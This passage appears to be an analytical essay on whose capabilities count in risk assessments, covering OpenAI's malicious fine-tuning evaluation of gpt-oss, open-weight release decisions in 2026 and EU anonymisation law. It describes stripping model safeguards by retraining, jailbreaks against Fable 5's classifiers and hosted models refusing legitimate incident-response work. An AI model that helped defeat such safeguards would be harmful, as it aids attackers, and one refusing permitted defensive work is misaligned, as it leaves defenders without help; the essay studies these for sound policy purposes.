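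Further training made even less difference to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon. Training on more hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses.

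They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay hidden inside a live system, where every failed attempt risks discovery.

OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. The researchers found that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but would not advance it significantly.

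### An expert tester and a novice threshold

In biology, the study combined three different ways of deciding whose means count.

| Part of the assessment | Whose means count | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | A well-funded team of specialists | The model as released |
| High threshold | A novice making a known biological weapon | The tools of 2021 |
| Added danger of the release | Nobody in particular, since only models take the tests | The open models of mid-2025 |

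Wallace and colleagues gave a model to experts and drew a conclusion about novices. They explain in a footnote that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data, which helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a novice who modifies the model will do no better than a specialist team, and one who downloads a modified copy gets at most what such a team produced. So if the team's version wouldn't help novices enough to cross the threshold, no version a novice is likely to have would either.

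The bound also assumes that nobody with greater means will improve the model further and share the result. And because no novice used gpt-oss in the study, it assumes that test scores are a good guide to how much a model helps a novice. The Active Site laboratory trial later gave some indirect support. Beginners with o3 showed no clear gain, so a model that troubleshoots worse than o3 probably wouldn't have helped them much either. However, the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

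The bound also does not apply to experts. A model that troubleshoots worse than a virologist can still save that virologist months of reading, which the study did not measure. This mismatch does not arise for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's threshold covers attackers of any kind and the researchers expected most of the catastrophic harm to come from advanced ones. But the specialist team cannot be assumed to be better equipped than the attackers it represents. A state agency might have better data on real attacks than OpenAI's researchers, who had no data on previously unknown software flaws.

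The marginal comparison is compatible with the threshold if a model has to pass both. OpenAI used it this way, first concluding that gpt-oss was below High and then separately considering whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. If gpt-oss had been above High, arguing that it added little to what rival models could do would have conflicted with the threshold's fixed baseline of 2021. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small steps could carry open models to High or beyond. They say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases but not how much more, so it is unclear what OpenAI would have done with a model that passed one test and failed the other.

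### Rivals without the same training

The researchers lacked the capacity to retrain every model or give each one the same tools, so they did neither for the three rivals. They therefore compared a gpt-oss pushed towards its limit with rivals more or less as their developers released them.

Comparing a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that weren't fine-tuned this way makes it look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. On TroubleshootingBench, the modified gpt-oss led the best rival, DeepSeek R1-0528, by 7.3 points. Malicious fine-tuning had raised gpt-oss's score by 2.7 points. If it had raised DeepSeek's score by the same amount, the lead would have shrunk to 4.6 points. As long as further training doesn't lower a rival's score, the real lead is no larger than the measured one. The bias therefore strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

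If the rivals' true worst case was higher than their scores suggest, the release looks better by comparison, but the danger that already existed in August 2025 was greater than the study indicates.

Differences in how easy the models are to run or retrain could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledge that test scores don't reflect this. The larger gpt-oss model takes up about 61 gibibytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Forkast gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, as 1.4 terabytes, more than twenty times as large. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. If two models get the same score but only one runs on a machine a student can rent, that model adds more danger from students.

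The added danger of releasing gpt-oss also depended on timing. When OpenAI began the comparison, the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI found them advanced enough that gpt-oss would add little. The added danger therefore fell during the evaluation, although gpt-oss had not changed.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before the release. METR (2025) published an account of its part on 23 October. It reviewed a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about tests and elicitation that the company could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its nondisclosure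 agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published text, although METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six:

- It corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA.
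- It showed how scores changed as a model used more computing power to answer.
- It stated the adversary's assumed computing budget, expertise and access to data.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability.

Among these changes, correcting the test lowered the scores, while better training data could only help the model. OpenAI acted on 11 of the outside reviewers' 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to run every test with a more elaborate method of choosing among several answers, because it expected little further gain.

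The unresolved recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability. Clear criteria matter because the verdict depended heavily on a few tests. According to METR, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it. Without it, o3 would still have scored below the experts only on the newly written TroubleshootingBench.

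On the tacit knowledge test, "the expert baseline" could mean the 63% that a strong individual expert scores or the 80% that the experts' most common answers score. Both o3 and the modified gpt-oss fall between the two. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below High gpt-oss stayed.

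METR also noted that the study's assumed adversary does not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Such a company might have more money and better data than any criminal, and no intention of harming anyone.

### How much to spend on elicitation

The start-up example suggests that a developer should set the budget by the best-equipped party likely to modify and share the model, whatever that party's motives. A budget based only on threat actors would be too small if the most ambitious retraining comes from drug companies. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that training on benign data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so harmless aims don't guarantee a harmless result.

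Testers can never prove that they have found the most a model can do. OpenAI says it designed its biology tests to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that its cyber results are probably lower bounds because better tools or methods could raise them. It is safer to treat both sets of results as lower bounds. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) similarly argues that a defence against retraining may survive a short attempt but fail in a longer one.

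Testing at several budgets would be more informative than testing at one. If $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million of retraining produced scores of 60%, 70% and 71%, a developer could be fairly confident that another million would change little, at least with the same method. If the scores were 40%, 55% and 70%, the verdict would depend almost entirely on where the testers stopped. In the gpt-oss study, taking the model's most common answer across many attempts did not improve scores on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and none of the additional methods tried for cyber tasks raised scores by more than four percentage points. Those results suggest a plateau for the particular methods tried.

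Any budget also ages, because weights stay in circulation while the cost of modifying them falls. Suppose a developer wants its verdict to hold for some years against an attacker with a given budget. It would then need to spend:

test budget = attacker's budget × 2^(years ÷ time in which costs halve)

If costs halve every year, an attacker with $1 million will be able to do in three years what costs $8 million today, or $64 million if costs halve every six months. Few developers could afford to test with budgets that large, and no budget is large enough for weights that people may use indefinitely. A developer can instead state how long it expects its result to hold and test the same weights again with newer tools. A bad result would come too late to withdraw the model, but it could still warn defenders and influence the next release.

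If the cost of a $1 million modification halved every year, it would take about ten years to fall to $1,000, so falling costs alone would be slow to bring the worst case within an ordinary person's reach. Two other changes can act much faster. AI models that write and debug training code can replace some of the expertise that the assumed adversary needed, and once one team publishes a modified model, everyone else can download it instead of paying to make it.

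The second change has already happened for safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center reported in July 2026 on altered open-weight models with almost no guardrails left. Specialist skills added to a model spread in the same way if the people who add them share their work, though a state or criminal group has good reasons to keep its best tools private.

### Tests from 2026

Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a later independent evaluation, from April 2026, that compared the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found that Kimi K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities but refused far fewer requests related to weapons. They also fine-tuned it with less than $500 of computing, at most a two-thousandth of the budget that OpenAI assumed. The two budgets probably covered different work, since removing refusals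 costs much less than adding specialist skill. But when a released model already has dangerous knowledge, removing refusals may be the step that matters.

Evaluators tested its successor, Kimi K3, before its weights were released in the summer of 2026. According to Forkast, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the average understates the danger from someone who can keep trying. A year earlier, no model had completed any of the simulations in the gpt-oss study without hints, though those simulations were different, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress. The reported results also appear to be for the model as its developer built it, and a retrained version might do better.

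Malicious fine-tuning can also reveal weaknesses in specialised models that work with biological data rather than conversation. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* presents BioRiskEval, a set of tests with an explicit adversary who tries to recover abilities that developers tried to exclude by filtering the training data. It reports that further training could get around the filtering. A low score on the published version of these models may therefore also not hold after fine-tuning.

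The comparison with hosted models has changed most since August 2025, when OpenAI could reassure readers by showing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was itself below High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High for both biology and cyberattacks. An open model can now be weaker than all of OpenAI's current models and still be above the High threshold. Zhang cites an estimate that open models lag the leading closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, open weights as capable as the GPT-5.6 family should appear between January and July 2027.

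## Release decisions when access cannot be taken back

Because a developer cannot recall published weights, it has to get the release decision right beforehand. This is the main reason people give for judging such releases by a worst-case actor.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Once the weights are public, anyone can obtain them.
2. Anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.
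3. Nobody can withdraw the copies.
4. Over the years that the copies circulate, a highly capable person or group may try to misuse them.
5. So the developer should plan for the most capable misuser over the model's whole life.

The first premise is true of downloading a model but less true of using it. Tse and colleagues observe that a release exposes the model to every kind of actor at once, just as someone who publishes a dataset can't choose who tries to identify the people in it. But Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips.

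The evidence for the second premise is strong. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered open models with every guardrail deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it. Adding knowledge that a model never learned is harder, so they consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences. Even then, a user can supply the missing information by connecting the model to documents that contain it.

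The third premise has almost no exceptions, and the fourth becomes more plausible with time. If there is a 2% chance each year that a capable group will attempt serious harm with the model, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is about 18%. A company could retire a hosted model after the first year. But old weights also become less useful to attackers as better models appear, so the 18% figure may greatly overstate the danger that one release adds. This objection depends on other developers publishing stronger models, which brings back the problem of baseline drift.

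The premises give a developer good reason to consider everyone who might ever obtain the weights, but they don't justify the conclusion that the decision should depend only on the most capable person among them. Publishing the weights sets the chance of access to 1 for every class of actor in the weighted sum, and a large class of weaker actors may still account for most of the added harm.

### The reply from substitutes

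Advocates of open weights reply that withholding a model does least to stop the most capable misusers. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access to a hosted model through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign model. It may also be able to distil a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted one's answers. A volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't do most of these things. On this view, withholding a model mainly deprives defenders, researchers and poorer users.

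Tse and colleagues describe what these people would lose. Some safety researchers need to examine a model's internal workings, which an API does not reveal. A clinic may have to keep patient records on its own computers or may lack a reliable internet connection. Speakers of less common languages may need to adapt a model themselves because large companies have little commercial reason to do it for them.

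The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can hamper defenders. According to Commey, the company's response team needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the evidence from reaching an outside company.

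This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence for publishing every model's weights. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions, or that responders could keep a vetted private copy that nobody else can download.

Substitutes also don't always arrive quickly. Commey cites tests from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from 2025, the lag was six to ten months. An attacker who waits will probably get a comparable model, but even a four-month delay may give defenders time to fix serious flaws. A particular attacker's wait could be shorter or longer than the measured lag, since a thief could get a model sooner and someone with little computing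 power could take longer.

The reply holds only for attackers who have substitutes for the model. People who would misuse a model only if it were easy to obtain may have no substitute, so releasing it could give them nearly all of its benefit. If the reply holds for the most capable misusers, developers should pay more attention to these less capable ones.

### Commey's model of withholding

Commey turns the disagreement into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can look for substitutes if a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic adversaries grow in number as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many independent organisations and software maintainers who could use the AI model for protection.

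The developer chooses among hosted or otherwise controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. If it withholds the model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after t years is:

chance of access = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ measures how quickly the group finds substitutes, and its average wait is 1/λ years. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance of access is 1 from the start. The expected capability that release adds by year t is therefore:

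added capability = usefulness of the model to the group × e^(−λt)

The table applies this to the first year, using Commey's illustrative values for sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) and defenders (λ = 0.70). Opportunistic adversaries have a λ close to zero.

| Group | Chance of access after a year of withholding | Chance after open release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
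| Defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0% | 100% | About 100 points |

Commey derives five main results:

- Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, they find substitutes faster.
- If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more capability to whichever finds substitutes more slowly.
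- Public release compares better with controlled access as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. There may be a single tipping point at which release becomes the better choice, or none at all if opportunistic misuse is severe enough.
- If release lets many more independent defenders contribute, greater productivity on their part moves this tipping point in favour of release.
- Early access for defenders creates a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

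The second result can reverse if the model is more useful for attack than defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ = 2 versus 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries. After one year, release has added 0.68 units of capability for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders.

The last result shows why a long period of early access may achieve little. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, one year of early access works only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because adversaries would still usually find a substitute before defenders deployed protection.

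Some of the assumptions are less realistic. Access is all or nothing, each group searches independently, and λ never changes. These assumptions exclude a leak that gives everyone access at once, which is one of the main dangers of a theft. The basic version also assumes that everyone can use public weights immediately, although some people would have to wait to run a model with Kimi K3's hardware requirements. When Commey allows for such delays, defenders must learn to use the model sooner than adversaries do for immediate release with safeguards to beat giving defenders early access.

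Commey chose the numerical values for illustration rather than estimating them from data. With the basic values, early access for defenders narrowly beats open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations, open weights with safeguards do best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. A wider range of values raises the share for controlled access to 32%, and a narrower one lowers it to 8%. The percentages depend on which values Commey tried, so they are not the probability that a policy is right.

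### When withholding helps

A simpler version of the comparison assumes that, over the coming year, full access to a new model would let defenders prevent $100 million of damage, sophisticated attackers cause $80 million and opportunistic attackers cause $30 million. If the developer withholds the model, 40% of defenders and 5% of opportunistic attackers still have an equivalent one. Release would therefore add 60% of the defenders' full effect and 95% of the opportunistic attackers'.

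The three columns below differ in how many sophisticated attackers have an equivalent model and in how much harm opportunistic attackers would do.

| Effect of release | 90% of sophisticated attackers have a substitute | Only 20% have one | 90% have one, but opportunistic attackers do twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage that defenders prevent | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Damage by sophisticated attackers | $8 million | $64 million | $8 million |
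| Damage by opportunistic attackers | $28.5 million | $28.5 million | $57 million |
| Overall | $23.5 million less damage | $32.5 million more damage | $5 million more damage |

In the first case, withholding the model does more harm than good. In the second, withholding it prevents damage because most sophisticated attackers have no substitute. With the original figure for opportunistic harm, the tipping point comes when about 61% of sophisticated attackers have a substitute.

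The third case is a problem for both sides of the argument. Sophisticated attackers do gain little from a release because they have substitutes, but withholding still reduces the damage from everyone else. A developer who planned only for the most capable misuser would count $8 million of added damage and miss another $57 million.

The same figures can show how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a developer thinks the first two cases are equally likely, will learn after three months which is true, and expects damage to accrue evenly through the year. Its choices have these expected effects:

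- Publishing the weights now adds $4.5 million of damage, the average of the two cases.
- Publishing them now and withdrawing them if the news is bad would prevent $7.7 million, if withdrawal were possible.
- Waiting three months and publishing only if the news is good prevents $8.8 million.

Waiting is clearly better than publishing now because the developer is uncertain and can't withdraw the weights later. This doesn't assume that the worst case is true. Waiting would be much less attractive if the developer expected to learn nothing in those three months, since the delay would still deprive defenders of the model's benefits.

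### Three releases in 2026

Three releases from 2026 gave the public very different amounts of access to a model's hacking abilities.

| Model | Who gets its full hacking ability | Implied reference actor | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Any attacker outside that group | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody, unless they defeat the safeguards | Persistent attackers, including well-resourced ones | Yes |
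| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who can run the weights | Someone who can already download a rival open model | No |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software received access. The stated aim was to give defenders a head start.

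Anthropic's choice was actor-relative, because it judged the model acceptable in the hands of Cisco but not of the general public. For the public, it also came close to a worst-case rule, because Anthropic excluded anyone it had not approved and so did not need to decide whether a novice, a criminal gang or a state was the greatest danger.

Early results were promising but did not show that the head start had worked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, but in Commey's model a flaw counts only once a defender has deployed a fix. The announcement also extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which protects more software but gives attackers more ways in. If each partner had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the yearly chance of at least one such failure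 would be about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200, though Anthropic could still close the account afterwards.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

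The reference actor depends on the subject. For biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons, but it chose to redirect most requests, citing concern about "well-resourced malicious actors" as one reason. For cyberattacks, it expected determined attempts to get around the safeguards, for example by people who could profit from an attack. The rule against distillation concerns developers of rival models, who might pass similar abilities on to others without safeguards.

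Anthropic did not claim that the safeguards would stop everyone. Outside testers in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The company aimed to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could detect and block them before anyone used them on a large scale. It keeps records of requests for 30 days to help with this. A developer that releases open weights can't use this strategy.

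Anthropic had to withdraw the model within three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The order was actor-relative, since it excluded users by nationality, and such rules are hard to apply if the developer can't tell the actors apart. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

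The company later found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Defenders who relied on either model lost it without warning, which could not have happened with weights they had already downloaded. The worst-case argument leaves out this advantage of irreversible release.

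Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, first through its own apps and API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. The company published the weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

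Constantin gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's stated reason concerns other models, not a particular attacker, so the implied reference actor is someone who can already download the best rival model. For that person, the released version adds little on this test, while the uncut version would have scored higher than any other open model in the table. For someone who has only Kimi K3, the release adds nearly 48 percentage points. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

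The cuts may also be temporary, because anyone with enough computing power can train the public weights on cyberattack material. The uncut version's 90.5% roughly indicates what they might recover. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot made its cuts only at that later stage, any hacking knowledge that K3 had already absorbed is probably still in the new model. The cuts would then hinder casual misusers more than the well-equipped adversary that OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss tests.

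### Repeating the assessment after release

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sorts open-weight releases into three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model in full only if the risk would remain acceptable after others had modified it. They should stage or restrict access to yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models.

Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after any important change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools or form of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need new tests even if it has the same base as K3. So would a hosted model whose developer decided to publish the weights.

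The developer makes most of these changes. Once the weights are public, other people's actions can also change the risk. Commey would therefore have developers review a release decision after new foreign models appear, running costs fall sharply, someone removes the guardrails, or defenders fail to deploy promised protections.

Developers will find it hard to gather evidence for these reviews. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for abuse of similar hosted models, monitoring altered copies on public websites and sharing warnings across the industry. These methods are more likely to reveal careless users than a state agency running a private copy. A developer that sees no sophisticated misuse therefore has only weak evidence that there is none.

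If a new assessment moves a published model into the red zone, the framework's focus shifts to others who can limit the damage, such as hosting sites, which can check who downloads a model, and companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen their orders. Tse and colleagues also include society's ability to withstand harm in the threshold itself, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country and unacceptable in a poorly defended one. Because public weights reach both countries, a developer has to decide which country's defences to assume, as well as which actor's means.

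## Whose means count in data protection law

Whether data protection law applies at all depends on whose means of identifying people count. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with random codes, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends the coded records to a university. Only the hospital can then identify the patients. If the records are personal data in the university's hands, the university needs a legal ground for using them, must protect them, and answers to a regulator for any misuse. If they are anonymous, data protection law doesn't apply to what the university does with them.

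The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person", but does not specify who must be able to identify that person. Recital 26, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, partly answers this by stating that assessors should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, "either by the controller or by another person", to identify someone directly or indirectly. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and technology.

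The main difficulty is interpreting the words "another person". They could mean anyone in the world, or only people whose help the holder could realistically get and people whom the data might realistically reach.

### The absolute and relative readings

On the absolute reading, data are personal in everyone's hands if anyone can link them to a person. The university's records would be personal because the hospital still has the list. The best argument for this reading is that a holder who can't identify anyone may sell the file to someone who can, or lose it to a thief who can. The first holder's inability to identify anyone then no longer protects the patients. An absolute rule also gives each file a single status that everyone who handles it can rely on, and it stops a company from escaping the law by keeping names in one subsidiary and records in another.

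On the relative reading, the same file can be personal for the hospital and anonymous for the university. The best argument for this reading is that many legal duties assume that the holder knows whom the data concern. A patient has a right to a copy of her records, for example, but the university couldn't find them without her code. The words "reasonably likely" also favour the relative reading, since they would have little effect if one list of codes held elsewhere made every copy personal. Taken to its limit, the absolute reading would cover almost any detailed record, because someone could usually work out whom it describes.

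### From IP addresses to a press release

Four judgments from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, have shaped the law. The latest, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), also summarises the first three.

The first, *Breyer* (2016), arose when Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. The addresses changed with each connection, so the government couldn't identify a visitor from an address alone, but the visitor's internet provider had the details needed to do so. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal means of obtaining those details from the provider. German law appeared to provide such means, because after a cyberattack the government could turn to the authorities,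 who could get the details and prosecute.

The judgment offers support for both the absolute and the relative reading. The government did not hold the identifying information itself, which favors the absolute reading. But the Court looked closely at what this particular website operator could do under German law, which would have been unnecessary if the provider's records alone made the addresses personal data for everyone.

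*Scania* (2023) concerned vehicle identification numbers, the serial numbers that manufacturers give to individual vehicles. A German association of parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to supply these numbers along with repair information. The Court held that such a number is personal data for a dealer who can reasonably link it to an individual owner, for example through a registration document, though it is not personal data in itself. If Scania supplies the number to such a dealer, it is indirectly personal data for Scania too. The test is still relative, but a holder now has to consider the means of the people it supplies as well as its own.

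*OC v Commission* (March 2024) extended the inquiry to the readers of a publication. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a researcher whom it accused of misusing a grant. The release did not name her, but it gave details such as her nationality, her sex and her father's occupation, which readers could combine with information on the internet. The Court of Justice held that the lower court was wrong to consider the risk of identification insignificant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that because press releases are meant for journalists, the assessment had to cover at least investigative journalists, whose research skills exceed an average person's.

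### The coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred the Spanish bank Banco Popular to a buyer. Shareholders and creditors lost their investments, and the SRB invited them to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. The SRB removed the names from the comments and gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a name. It then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for the compensation decision.

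Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, agreed that the SRB should have told them. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data once they reached Deloitte. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined the comments from Deloitte's point of view. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, and the Court interprets the two alike.

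On appeal, the EDPS rejected both the absolute and the strictly relative reading and argued for an "objective" test based on the context. It told the judges that an absolute rule would make every dataset personal and the law impossible to enforce. It also argued that a strictly relative rule would make anonymising data too easy, since an organisation could give the identities to one company and the remaining data to another. The status of the data would then also depend on countless potential recipients whose means nobody could foresee. In this case, the SRB and Deloitte were using the comments for the same purpose and the SRB had kept the list, so the EDPS considered identification a reasonable possibility and thought it was up to the SRB to prove otherwise.

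The Court of Justice of the European Union gave judgment on 4 September 2025. Its first relevant holding went against the supervisor. Pseudonymised data, meaning data whose link to a person depends on separately kept information such as a list of codes, are not personal for everyone in all cases. The comments remained personal for the SRB, but they could be non-personal for Deloitte on two conditions:

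- Deloitte could not undo the SRB's protective measures while it controlled the processing.
- Those measures really did stop Deloitte from identifying the authors, including by comparing the comments with other information.

The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, but it explained that "another person" covers only people who have, or may have, access to means that they are reasonably likely to use. It added that if a recipient passes coded data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal both for that transfer and for anything the third party then does with them.

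The second holding went against the SRB. An organisation that collects personal data must tell people at the time of collection who may receive the data, and the Court held that this duty depends on the collector's ability to identify people at that time. One purpose of the duty is to let people decide whether to hand over their data, and they can't make that choice later, when a recipient's abilities become known. The SRB knew whose data it was collecting, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone.

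The Court therefore set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a decision on a separate complaint about good administration. In the hospital example, the hospital would have to tell patients about the university when it collected their records, even if those records later became anonymous to the university. This largely answers the supervisor's worry about splitting data between companies, because the company that collects the data keeps its duties. It gives less protection to people whose data have already reached a recipient that wrongly believes it can't identify them.

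The judgment left room for disagreement about how relative the definition has become. The rule on onward transfers and the holding on the duty to inform both limit the relative reading, because under each, data can be personal even when one party can't identify anyone. But the judgment is hard to read as a return to the absolute approach, because the Court expressly rejected the claim that coded data are always personal for everyone.

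### Relevant entities and chains of means

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted its draft guidelines for public consultation, so the details may change. They set out how organisations should decide whether data are anonymous, and the first step is to identify for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous. The draft uses the term "relevant entities" for the parties whose position matters.

The actors whose means count usually include everyone who receives the data, directly or indirectly, and may include people who should never have received them. The EDPB mentions rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, police forces, domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. An organisation doesn't have to consider all of them in every case. Even an intelligence agency with highly skilled analysts is irrelevant if it can't realistically get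 the data and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can.

Under a special rule for contractors, data processed on a client's behalf are personal for the contractor whenever they are personal for the client. An agency hired to analyse a retailer's customer records is covered by this rule even if it cannot identify the customers itself. Deloitte's inability to decode the comments would therefore not have mattered if it had only been processing them on the SRB's behalf. An independent research institute that receives coded hospital records and decides for itself how to use them is instead judged by its own means.

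Once an organisation knows who the relevant entities are, it has to assess each one's means, including help from others. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company wants to share data with a business partner and discovers that a certain technique would identify the people in the data. The company knows that the partner's own staff couldn't carry out the technique, but the partner could easily hire somebody who can, so the technique still counts among the partner's means.

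The organisation should consider how likely it is that every step will succeed. Suppose a partner would need to find a specialist, buy a second dataset and match the two datasets, with chances of success of 50%, 20% and 10%. If these chances are independent, the partner has a 1% chance of completing all three steps. The risk need not be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be "insignificant", which neither the Court nor the EDPB has defined as a percentage.

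### Motive and illegality

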